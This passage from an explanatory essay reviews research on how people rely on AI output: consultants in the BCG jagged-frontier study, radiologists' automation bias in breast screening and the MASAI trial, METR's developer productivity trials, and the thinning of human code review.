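If workers came to rely on the AI more as it improved, the harm would fall proportionally less than the number of failures. Suppose 20 tasks in every 100 are outside the frontier, and using the AI lowers workers' accuracy on them by 19 percentage points, as GPT-4 did on the Kleding case. Workers then lose about 3.8 right answers per 100 tasks. Now suppose a better model leaves only five tasks outside the frontier, but workers adopt its wrong answer on 80% of them, instead of the 23% or so estimated for the Kleding case. If they could have solved 84.5% of these tasks alone, they lose about 3.4 right answers per 100 tasks, only about a tenth fewer than before, even though the AI fails a quarter as often.

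The 80% figure is invented, and the better model would presumably also help more on the other 95 tasks. The example shows only that the harm depends on how people respond to a better model as well as on how often it fails. The recruiters followed the better of two imperfect AIs more often, so it would be unwise to assume that people's response stays the same as models improve.

### When a sometimes misleading AI is still worth using

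Even if some tasks stay outside the frontier, a worker may be better off with AI overall. Suppose she uses it for everything. It improves her results by *G* on each task inside the frontier and worsens them by *H* on each task outside. If *q* is the share of her tasks that are outside, the average change per task is:

(1 − *q*) × *G* − *q* × *H*

Her average gain per task is positive as long as *q*, the share of her tasks outside the assistant's competence, is below the break-even share, *G* ÷ (*G* + *H*). With a gain (*G*) of 10 points on tasks inside and a loss (*H*) of 19 on tasks outside, that share is 10 ÷ 29, or about 34%. She gains an average of 7.1 points per task if a tenth of her tasks are outside, and loses 4.5 if half are.

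A worker can do better if she recognises some of the tasks outside the frontier and does them herself. If she spots half of them and still uses AI on the tasks it is good at, the average loss falls to 9.5 points and the break-even share rises to 51%. She can therefore benefit from AI without recognising every task outside the frontier.

#### Why the BCG results do not fit the formula

The loss of 19 points comes from the Kleding case, but the gain of 10 is invented because the experiment has no matching figure. The formula works only if *G* and *H* are in the same units, but the product-launch tasks were scored out of 10 and the Kleding recommendations as right or wrong. The break-even share depends heavily on how one tries to convert these scores to a common unit.

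| What counts as the outcome | Gain inside | Loss outside | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers on both (invented gain) | 10 points | 19 points | 34% |
| Percentage change in marks inside and in right answers outside | 32% | 23% | 58% |
| Graders' marks on both, using coherence for the Kleding notes | 1.4 marks | None (a gain of 1.3 marks) | None: AI always pays |
| Money, if a wrong brand costs $20,000 | $1,000 | $3,800 | 21% |
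| Money, if a wrong brand costs $1 million | $1,000 | $190,000 | 0.5% |

In the second row, a 1% rise in marks offsets a 1% fall in right answers, though nobody has shown that the two are worth the same. The third leaves out whether the recommendation was right. Money would be the proper common unit, but the experiment didn't measure the value of a better press release or the cost of choosing the wrong brand, so the dollar figures are also invented. They show that the cost of an error can matter more than anything the experiment measured.

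The experiment can't provide an estimate of *q* either, because the researchers did not sample tasks from a consultant's ordinary week. Dell'Acqua and colleagues expect most knowledge work to include tasks on both sides of the frontier, but they don't estimate the proportions.

The formula also assumes that tasks are independent, so that a good result on one can make up for a bad result on another. In much professional work, later tasks depend on earlier ones. A consultant who chooses the wrong brand will go on to propose improvements to that brand, and the client will have little use for them, however good they are. Dell'Acqua and colleagues similarly warn that a single hard task outside the frontier can lower overall performance disproportionately.

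#### Who gains and who bears the error

The break-even share adds everyone's gains and losses together, but they may fall on different people. A consultant who uses GPT-4 finishes sooner and hands in a better-written note, but if the note names the wrong brand, the client bears most of the loss. The average improvement in the firm's work does not help a client whose case was one of the rare failures.

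This objection is weaker when the people who benefit from the AI are also the ones harmed by its errors. A client who hires the firm for a long project may benefit overall even if the AI misleads its consultants once. Consultants without AI also give bad advice. The objection is strongest for one-off decisions with large consequences, such as a diagnosis, because a patient harmed by an error may never benefit from the AI's successes. A hospital or firm also has too little reason to prevent errors if it benefits from the time AI saves while others bear the harm.

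### When checking the AI pays

Checking would avoid the choice between relying on the AI and refusing its help, but it costs time. A check is worth doing if:

chance of error × chance of catching it × cost of the error > cost of the check

Suppose a check takes a consultant 20 minutes, worth $50, and has an even chance of catching a mistake that would cost $2,000. The check pays if the chance of a mistake is above 5%. If the AI is wrong 2% of the time, the expected benefit is $20, so she should skip the check and accept that the AI will sometimes mislead her. Checking every time would cost her more than the mistakes do, although an observer who saw only the mistakes might call her careless.

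This is the strongest defence of relying on AI, since it doesn't depend on the AI being perfect or on workers being lazy. It applies better to ordinary work than to the Kleding case, where consultants had time to spare and gained nothing from finishing early.

Checking can also introduce errors, which the formula doesn't account for. Suppose the AI is wrong 5% of the time, and a worker who checks its answers catches half of its mistakes but wrongly overturns 3% of its good answers. In 1,000 tasks, she corrects 25 answers and spoils about 28, so she would do better not to check even if checking took no time or effort. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study seem to have had this problem, as they apparently overturned more good recommendations than bad ones.

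#### Why a misjudged error rate undermines the defence

The defence fails if the worker is wrong about the chance of error on the task at hand. Suppose the consultant assumes the AI is wrong 2% of the time, its record on her usual work. On a case like Kleding, the true chance might be 90%. The check would then be worth $900, but she values it at $20 and skips it. Her decision is reasonable given what she believes, but the client will probably get the wrong answer. A jagged frontier makes this mistake likely, and she may never learn of it because she will rarely discover errors she didn't look for.

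Wiles and colleagues provide some evidence that correctly judging what the AI can do matters. Before the tasks, they asked consultants to predict which of seven problems GPT-4 could solve. On the prediction task, ChatGPT raised scores by 32 points among consultants who got at least four right and by 13 points among the others. The gains did not clearly differ between the two groups on the coding or statistics tasks, so the result may be partly luck. Using ChatGPT did not improve these judgements, as consultants who had used it were more likely than the control group to overrate GPT-4 afterwards.

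Sack and colleagues suggest that companies regularly benchmark their AI tools and have them warn users when a task is outside the tools' capabilities. A reliable warning would give workers the error rate they need to decide whether to check the output. The company would have to repeat the tests with each new model, and for tasks like the Kleding case it would also need someone who already knew the right answer.

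## Does experience protect radiologists when the AI is wrong?

If nobody has tested an AI on a task, the remaining safeguard is a professional who knows enough to spot its errors. Breast screening is a good place to find out how well this safeguard works, because biopsies and later check-ups show who had cancer.

The main explanations of why AI errors harm radiologists' performance have different implications. If radiologists stop checking, experience will help only those who still look carefully. If experts double-count evidence, an excellent radiologist may be as vulnerable as a beginner, because she has already noticed much of what the AI detected. If the harm occurs only in narrow circumstances, AI should do little damage in everyday screening, even if it does harm in experiments.

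Medical researchers often use "automation bias" for any tendency to accept automated suggestions. What they measure is mostly over-reliance on particular cases.

### Wrong suggestions presented as an AI's

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) and assign each a BI-RADS category, a standard grade that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a suggested category. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from an AI system, but the researchers had chosen them. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

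| | Inexperienced | Moderately experienced | Very experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | 11 | 11 | 5 |
| Right category when the suggestion was right | 79.7% | 81.3% | 82.3% |
| Right category when the suggestion was wrong | 19.8% | 24.8% | 45.5% |
| Difference in percentage points | 59.9 | 56.5 | 36.8 |

The very experienced readers had practised for more than 15 years on average, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). When the AI suggested the wrong category, they did better than the other readers but still chose the wrong category for more than half of the mammograms. With only five people in the group, the size of their advantage is uncertain.

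The differences in the table overstate the harm from wrong suggestions because the experiment compares them with right suggestions, which presumably raised accuracy, rather than with no AI. If the inexperienced readers would have been right on 60% of the mammograms without AI, for example, right suggestions raised their accuracy by about 20 points and wrong ones lowered it by about 40.

These averages imply that, over the 40 mammograms, the inexperienced readers were right about 62% of the time and the very experienced readers, with fifteen years of practice, about 71%. A reader who accepted every suggestion would have been right 70% of the time. The inexperienced readers did worse because they rejected some correct suggestions and still erred on most of the mammograms where the suggestion was wrong.

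### Experience and the average effect of AI

In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) looked for a link between experience and the effect of real AI predictions. They reanalysed data on 140 radiologists from Agarwal and colleagues' chest X-ray experiment with CheXpert, using 15 findings instead of two. They measured error against the specialist panel's average probability for each finding rather than its yes-or-no verdict.

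The AI's effect ranged from raising one radiologist's error by 1.3 points to lowering another's by 1.4. A perfect predictor of who benefits would split the radiologists into two halves, one whose error fell by an average of 0.47 points and one whose error rose by an average of 0.36.

Yu and colleagues tried to predict the effect of AI assistance from a survey completed by 136 of the radiologists, which covered years of experience (the median was six), specialisation in chest radiology and previous use of AI tools. The radiologists predicted to gain less from these three characteristics improved by 0.09 points, and those predicted to gain more improved by 0.07. None of the characteristics was a better predictor on its own.

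Diagnostic skill did not reliably predict the AI's effect either. When Yu and colleagues measured skill and the AI's effect on the same cases, weak readers seemed to gain most, but only because scores that are low by chance tend to rise when measured again. The link disappeared when they measured skill on one set of cases and the AI's effect on another.

Other studies suggest that junior doctors gain more from AI. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, a comparison from Singapore, AI raised the accuracy of junior residents by 3.1 points and of senior residents by 4.3. Consultants gained 1.6 points, which could be due to chance. The gain was clear for residents and unclear for consultants, but that does not establish that AI helps the two groups differently.

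Yu and colleagues compared average effects over all cases, so their result leaves open whether experience protects radiologists against wrong predictions. CheXpert was within 20 points of the panel on roughly four-fifths of the assessments, so experienced radiologists could have been better at rejecting its rare large errors without this showing up in the average.

#### What inaccurate predictions did

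The size of the AI's error was a much better guide to its effect than anything about the radiologist.

| Gap between the AI's prediction and the panel's probability | Average change in radiologists' error with AI |
|---|---|
| Under 20 points | 0.7 points lower |
| 20 to 40 | 1.5 points higher |
| 40 to 60 | 3.6 points higher |
| 60 to 80 | 6.6 points higher |
| Over 80 | 16.8 points higher |

When the AI was off by more than 80 points, the radiologists' error rose by only about 17 points, so they discounted most of the mistake. AI errors this large made up fewer than two in every thousand assessments, which helps explain why the average effect of AI was close to zero.

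The pattern held for eight of the 15 findings and reversed for two, pneumonia and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material). It was also unclear when the researchers scored how well radiologists ranked patients instead of how accurate their probability estimates were. They caution that the cases may explain part of the pattern, because an X-ray the AI misreads may also be one on which a radiologist is unsure and easily swayed. Experiments like Dratsch's avoid this problem by planting errors at random, which is their main advantage.

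### Newer experiments with wrong AI output

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested readers on mistakes made by a real product, Lunit's mammography software, and also measured how they did without it. Ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms between 2024 and 2025. Six weeks later they read the same mammograms with the software, which marks suspicious areas and gives each a score. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the software missed and 14 women without cancer whom it flagged.

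On the cancers that the software missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% without the software to 39% with it. A typical reader found about ten of the 14 alone and five or six with the software, so long experience did not protect them. Everyone read without AI first, so the design cannot fully separate the software's effect from that of a second reading, but a second reading alone seems unlikely to nearly halve sensitivity. This is stronger evidence of harm than Dratsch's because it compares the same people with and without AI.

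The readers' visual search also declined less than one might expect. Eye tracking recorded 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze) per second on the missed cancers with the software, compared with 0.47 without it. The breast radiologist Filippo Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, attributes the loss to readers looking less closely because they felt reassured by the screen. But a fall of about 6% seems too small to explain the whole loss. Some readers may have looked at the suspicious area and dismissed it because the software had not marked it, which would be a mistake in weighing evidence rather than a failure to check.

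The false alarms had the opposite effect. Readers cleared 39% of the healthy women whom the software had flagged, up from 21% without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram that six of the ten readers marked as suspicious without the software. Only two did so with it, although it had flagged three areas. The scores on those areas were 10% and 35%, so the low scores may have reassured readers more than the marks alarmed them.

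Pesapane led a study that tested experience more directly, though with only six breast radiologists, two at each of three experience levels. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that they read 200 mammograms without AI, then with it, then with AI and heatmaps showing which parts of the image had influenced it. The researchers secretly moved 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category, which made them wrong but still plausible.

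When the AI's advice came first, the radiologists followed the altered recommendation in 36% of cases. When they made their own reading first, they still revised it wrongly in 34% of the altered cases. When the advice came first, the least experienced pair followed it in 41.7% of the altered cases and the most experienced pair in 30%. This difference of about seven cases out of 60 could easily be due to chance. The heatmaps cut both kinds of error by about half, but the radiologists saw them only on their third reading of the same images.

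#### Wrong advice from a language model

Language models can give a plausible argument for a wrong diagnosis. The preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan from June to August 2025. Forty-four physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three cases.

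The group given flawed recommendations scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group given error-free ones. The adjusted difference was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the whole loss came from the three cases with errors, it averaged about 28 points on those cases. As in Dratsch's experiment, the comparison group received good advice, so part of the gap is help that the group with flawed recommendations did not get.

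The advice was optional, and according to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in each group consulted it. Many of the others presumably relied on their own knowledge, which suggests that the wrong advice had a larger effect on those who read it than the average across all participants.

### False alarms and missed disease

The experiments suggest that experience protects better when the AI reports something that is not there than when it overlooks something that is. In Dratsch's experiment, suggestions that overstated the category swayed inexperienced readers much more than very experienced ones, with average bias scores of 4.0 and 1.2. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found a similar pattern among nine readers looking for aneurysms, bulges in the brain's arteries. Among the scans on which the AI raised a false alarm,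 inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable without AI, but only 23% with its findings on screen. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both times.

Experience probably helps more with false alarms than with missed cancers because a false alarm marks a specific place to check. An experienced reader can look there and recognise a harmless variation. To find a missed cancer, the reader has to keep searching an image that the software has in effect cleared. In Taib's study, readers with long experience lost almost half of their sensitivity on the cancers that the AI missed.

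The evidence is mixed. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainee radiologists, misleading estimates nearly halved the accuracy of early-stage residents on malignant cases. Advanced residents, who had completed a training rotation in breast imaging, kept their accuracy. All of these doctors were still in training, so specific practice at the task, rather than long service, may have protected the advanced residents.

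In Yu and colleagues' study of chest X-rays, radiologists' error fell slightly when CheXpert's probability was up to 60 points too low, but rose when it was too high by the same amount. The study measured error as the distance from the panel's probability, so a smaller error does not necessarily mean fewer missed diseases. The low predictions may have corrected radiologists who tended to overstate the risk. Underestimates of more than 60 points come closest to a missed disease, and with those, radiologists' error rose by 3.6 points, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an improvement.

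### What a large screening trial found

The main check on these experiments is MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two screening groups between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, according to Lund University, the AI's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and the AI also marked suspicious findings. Radiologists remained responsible for the decision.

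In the trial, AI-supported screening reduced screen reading by 44% (ICT&health, *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers*, 2026). It detected 338 cancers, compared with 262 in the control group (Ya Libnan, *AI helped doctors find 29% more breast cancers*, 2026).

The final results came out in January 2026. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next round, or within two years if no further round is due.

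| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

If radiologists relied too much on the AI's reassurance and missed cancers they would otherwise have found, many of those cancers would surface between screening rounds. The rate of cancers found between rounds was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance to treat AI as no worse if they could rule out a 20% rise, so it narrowly met their standard.

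The gain in sensitivity is less impressive than it looks. Sensitivity here is the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening. The rates above imply about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. Screening with AI therefore found 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer appeared between rounds. Many of the other 65 or so would presumably have surfaced after two years, and some might never have caused illness. Finding cancers earlier can still be valuable, but the trial has not shown that AI reduces deaths.

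MASAI compared two ways of organising screening, rather than a radiologist's readings of the same image with and without AI. Its results therefore cannot separate the cancers that the AI helped radiologists find from those it led them to miss. They also do not show whether experienced radiologists benefited more, because Gommers and colleagues report sensitivity by the women's age, breast density and type of cancer, but not by who read the mammogram.

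### Why experiments and routine use can disagree

Experiments with planted errors estimate how much harm an AI does when it is wrong, while screening trials estimate its net effect across all cases, so their results can differ without contradicting each other.

The most important difference is how often the AI errs. The software missed 35% of the cancers in Taib's set because the researchers chose the cases that way. If readers' sensitivity falls by 32 points on the cancers the software misses, it would have to rise by about 17 points on the others to keep overall sensitivity the same. If the software missed only 10% of cancers, a gain of less than four points on the others would be enough. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review, also warns against applying Dratsch's figures directly to practice, because the system was simulated and often wrong.

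In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, the AI was wrong in 12% of cases. Readers followed it in 70% of the cases where it missed an abnormality and in 76% of its false alarms. Even so, their ability to rank abnormal scans above normal ones rose with AI assistance from 68.9% to 90%, where guessing would score 50%.

Rare errors may also be harder to catch. A radiologist who notices that the software is wrong on a third of mammograms has reason to become wary, as the recruiters with the weaker AI seemed to do, while one who has seen it perform well for months has no such reason. Experiments with many errors may therefore exaggerate the total harm but understate the harm from each mistake.

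#### Readers who know it is a test

Participants in a reading experiment may take less care than they would at work, or more care because someone is measuring their performance. These effects may be small, since the radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment did about as well as the patients' original radiologists.

The mix of cases probably matters more. Two-thirds of the women in Taib's test had cancer, compared with fewer than one in a hundred in MASAI. Readers who expect to find cancer flag more healthy women, which may partly explain why Taib's readers cleared only 21% of the difficult healthy cases without AI. In an editorial reported by Diagnostic Imaging (2025), the vision researcher Jeremy Wolfe puts the prevalence of cancer in North American screening at about 0.4% and stresses that prevalence strongly affects how people search. Readers tend to miss more of what they are looking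 for when it is rare. In routine screening, they may therefore gain more from an AI that marks suspicious areas, and may also be quicker to accept that an unmarked image is normal.

#### Second readers

In most experiments, one person reads the image and their answer is final. Many screening programmes use two readers, so the second reader may catch a cancer the first missed.

Double reading helps less if both readers see the same AI output. Suppose two readers judge independently and the clinic recalls a woman if either is suspicious. They would find about 92% of the cancers in Taib's set without AI and about 63% with it, a loss of 29 points. Both figures are higher than for one reader. A single reader with AI would find 39%, which is 53 points lower than two readers without it.

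That last comparison resembles what could happen in MASAI when the AI gave a cancer a low risk score, because only one radiologist would then usually have read the mammogram. The interval cancer rate did not rise, which suggests that such cases were few or that the AI's help elsewhere made up for them.

Second readers may be more sceptical of a machine than of a colleague. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared double readings in which the first opinion came from an AI with those in which it came from a radiologist. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds that the second reader reached the right decision were about twice as high if that opinion had come from the AI. Final accuracy was still lower when the AI went first (80.8% compared with 85%) because the AI raised more false alarms.

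Good early results do not guarantee good results in routine use. Pesapane points out that American hospitals widely adopted an earlier generation of computer-aided detection, and that studies of hundreds of thousands of women later failed to find the expected benefit. NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* announced a larger test in November 2026, which will examine whether one specialist with AI can replace two for most images. Nearly 700,000 women are due to take part over three years. If the software misses a cancer, finding it will then depend on one specialist disagreeing with the software, which the NHS readers in Taib's study often failed to do.

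## Can software developers tell whether AI helped them?

Software developers get feedback much sooner than radiologists, who may not learn for years, if ever, that they missed a cancer because their software did not mark it. Developers can see whether a program runs and how long the work took, so those working on code they know well should be especially well placed to tell when an AI assistant has hindered them. METR tested this in 2025 by asking experienced developers how AI had changed their speed and comparing their answers with the time they took.

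### METR's 2025 trial

Open-source projects publish their code, and outsiders can propose changes, which regular contributors review before accepting. Becker and colleagues recruited 16 regular contributors to large open-source projects. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had more than a million lines of code. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

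Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then flipped a simulated coin for almost every task to decide whether AI was allowed. The developers could use any AI tool, or none, on 136 tasks and had to work without generative AI on the other 110. They did most of the work in February and March 2025, mainly using Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet when AI was allowed. They reported how long each task took, including time spent on changes a reviewer asked for, and usually recorded their screens.

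| | Completion time with AI, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 24% shorter |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | 38% shorter |
| Forecast by 34 economists | 39% shorter |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 20% shorter |
| Measured | 19% longer (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39% longer) |

A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes with it, yet the developers believed afterwards that it had taken about 80. According to Fortune, the result surprised both the researchers and the developers.

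The slowdown is less certain than the misjudgement, because the interval starts at 2% and the true slowdown could be close to zero. Even a 2% slowdown would be 22 percentage points from what the developers believed.

The 19% figure is also an adjusted one. Dividing the average time with AI by the average time without it gives a slowdown of 34%, but the tasks on which developers could use AI happened to be slightly harder. METR corrected for this with the developers' own forecasts:

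log(time taken) = *α* + *β* × AI + *δ* × log(forecast time without AI)

Here AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not. *β* compares tasks with and without AI that the developers had expected to take equally long, and e^*β* − 1 converts it to a percentage. A slowdown of 19% corresponds to a *β* of about 0.17. Three other ways of adjusting the figures gave similar results.

### What may have slowed the developers down

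Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible reasons for the slowdown. They found evidence for five, evidence against six and no clear answer on the other ten. They warn that the trial was too small to test each reason properly.

Four of the five likely reasons for the slowdown concern how well the AI suited the work. The developers knew their projects very well, so they had less to gain from help. AI seems to have slowed them more on the kinds of task they had done before. The projects were also large and complicated, and much of what a contributor needed to know was not written down, such as which odd-looking line of code had to stay because an older version of the program depended on it. Finally, the AI's output was unreliable. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and one spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before discarding the changes and writing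 the code himself.

The remaining likely reason for the slowdown is the developers' optimism about the AI. Developers who noticed that it was slowing them down could have stopped using it, so their misjudgement may have caused part of the slowdown.

These developers still checked the AI's work. Three-quarters said they read every line it wrote, and all said they had to modify its code. In the recordings, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. The developers seem to have kept their standards and taken longer as a result, while the consultants who gave the Kleding case to GPT-4 saved time but were less accurate.

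Becker and colleagues consider six explanations for the slowdown unlikely, including an unfamiliar code editor, outdated models and cheating on the tasks where AI wasn't allowed. Lack of practice with the tools is harder to rule out. The one developer with more than 50 hours' experience of Cursor seemed to work about 25% faster with AI. After the paper came out, a second developer told METR that he had misreported his experience and had actually used Cursor for more than 100 hours. AI had slowed him down, and counting him among the experienced users moves the group's estimated gain to roughly zero.

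#### Time lost on tasks the AI could partly do

The trial measured how long tasks took, not whether AI leads developers to wrong answers. A colleague usually reviewed the code before it was added to the project, and its quality looked similar with and without AI. In Davison's article *Does AI really make coding faster?*, Nate Rush, one of the researchers, stresses that the study "only speaks to time savings," which are one part of productivity.

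The tasks in METR's trial were not clearly outside the AI's competence. METR had preliminary evidence that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working alone, could often write the core of a solution on several of these projects, but it typically left out documentation or tests, or broke the project's style rules. An expert may take longer to finish such a solution than to write one from scratch, while a newcomer might find it a useful start. Becker and colleagues say that their results are compatible with large gains on small new projects or unfamiliar code, and that the trial does not show that AI slows down most developers.

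### Why the developers misjudged the effect

Rush told Davison that the study does not fully explain the gap between what developers believed and what the trial measured. However, the trial's records make some explanations more likely than others.

The best-supported explanation is that the developers had no direct comparison, because nobody did the same task both with and without AI. The average developer finished about 15 tasks, eight or nine with AI and seven without, and task times vary a great deal for reasons unrelated to AI. Even with all 246 tasks, METR's interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%. By a rough calculation from that interval, a developer who ran the same analysis on his own 15 tasks would get a range from about 36% less time with AI to more than twice as much. To detect a 19% slowdown reliably, he would need roughly 400 tasks, each randomly assigned to be done with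 or without AI.

The developers could therefore learn very little from experience about how the AI affected their speed. Consistent with this, they expected it to save 24% of their time and afterward believed it had saved 20%. They had no general difficulty judging time, since their forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the time the tasks took, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

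The lack of a comparison explains why the developers didn't discover the slowdown, but not why their estimates were optimistic. The ease of working with AI may have contributed. One developer said it "felt like less effort," and another said he hadn't really thought about some of the problems, though a third noticed no difference. If people judge how long a job took partly by how tired it made them, easier work will seem quicker. After the study, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor. Some may have liked how easy it made the work, in which case continuing to use it wasn't a mistake, even though they had misjudged its speed.

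#### Waiting time

The recordings give limited support to another common explanation, that developers forget the time they spend waiting for the AI. When developers could use AI, they spent about 4% of their time waiting for output, or roughly five minutes of a 119-minute task. That is far less than the 39-minute gap between what they believed and what METR measured. They were also idle for a somewhat larger share of their time with AI than without it, and one admitted to browsing Twitter while the AI worked.

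The developers reported the measured times themselves, which is further evidence against this explanation. When METR used the length of the screen recordings instead, the slowdown was 25%, compared with 24% from the reported times for the same tasks. On average, the developers accurately reported how long the tasks took, but they misjudged how long the tasks would have taken without AI.

#### Doing more than the task required

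Some developers may also have mistaken extra work for speed. A developer who ends up with better tests than he had planned may feel that AI made him faster. One said that without AI he would not have put so much effort into getting a project's tooling right. Developers wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of forecast time when they could use AI, though this difference could be due to chance. Those who said they had expanded their tasks with AI were slowed less than the others, so the extra work probably does not explain the slowdown.

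### The follow-up trial

METR began a second trial in August 2025, when many developers had moved to coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which edit files and run programs themselves. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports data from ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR kept the same design but paid developers $50 an hour instead of $150.

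The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time on tasks with AI (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more), and the new developers took an estimated 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, but METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026. It calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join a study that would forbid it on half their tasks. Between 30% and 50% of the participants told METR they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One said he avoided submitting any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20 hours by hand. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

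Suppose AI halves the time a developer needs for five of his ten equally long tasks and makes no difference to the other five. It saves him 25% of his total time. If he withholds from the trial three of the tasks that AI speeds up, the trial will find a saving of only 14%. METR therefore considers its estimates a likely lower bound on the gain.

That inference depends on developers being able to tell which tasks AI helps with. The developers held tasks back because they expected AI to save them a lot of time, but those in the first trial had also expected savings on tasks that AI slowed down. If the later expectations were also too high, the missing tasks would change the estimate less than METR supposes. METR's reading is still reasonable, because the models had improved considerably on its own time-horizon measure. But a developer's refusal to work without AI is better evidence of how much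 they like the tool than of how much time it saves them.

Agents also made it harder to measure how long a task takes. A developer may start an agent on one task and work on something else for 40 minutes while it runs. He could report that the first task took 40 minutes or five minutes, and either answer would be defensible.

Readers have both overstated and understated the new figures. *METR's developer productivity research* (2026), a blog post, corrects claims on social media and elsewhere that METR had now found an 18% productivity boost. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-written software, states that the follow-up left the estimate for the original developers essentially unchanged, but that estimate had moved from 19% slower to 18% faster.

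### Attempts to replace the missing comparison

Since the follow-up, METR has tried cheaper ways to estimate what AI contributes. METR (2026) took 5,305 transcripts of its own staff using Claude Code in January 2026 and had a language model estimate how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. By this estimate, AI made the seven staff members about 1.5 to 13 times as fast on those tasks. The researcher calls this a soft upper limit and believes the true productivity gain is much lower. The original problem remains, because nobody observed how long the tasks would take without AI and the model could only guess.

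Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 engineers, researchers, academics and managers. The median respondent said they did tasks three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. Speed can increase more than value because AI makes it easy to do things that hardly matter. For example, a researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week and be right about the time saved, even though her project barely needed the dashboard.

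METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. METR also examined seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample may lean towards those with strong feelings about AI.

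METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a November pilot in which every participant worked on the same task, so nobody could hold back the tasks that suited AI best. Participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains an AI model, and METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, making them about 1.8 times as fast. Because the pilot compared two AI models, it measures the gain from a better assistant rather than from having one at all.

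### Confidence in faulty code

Developers can also be wrong about the quality of their code. Neil Perry, Megha Srivastava and colleagues tested this in an experiment published in 2023 as *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* They gave 47 people, many of them students, programming tasks in which a careless solution would leave a security hole. Some participants could use an assistant built on codex-davinci-002, an OpenAI model from 2022, and the others worked without it.

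Participants with the AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without it, and were more likely to believe their code was secure. Participants who trusted the assistant less and phrased their requests more carefully produced fewer security flaws.

A small experiment with a 2022 model is a poor guide to how secure AI-written code is now. Developers may still misjudge their code's security, though, because the error depends on how people respond to code that looks finished. A security hole seldom stops a program from running, so testing whether the code ran would not have revealed it. The developers in METR's trial had more protection against such errors, since they knew their projects well and a colleague usually reviewed their work.

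### Errors that pass code review

Whether review still offers that protection depends on how carefully colleagues read AI-written code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer, meaning proposed sets of changes that are added to the main code. The company reached the goal in the tenth month, by which time it attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI.

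As the volume of pull requests grew, the share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by AI rose from 19% to 84%.

The company's records show no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reverted earlier changes fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to propose a bug fix in the same place than a new feature. AI-written changes were about as likely to be merged as others, although He and colleagues point out that this means little once review has become more lenient.

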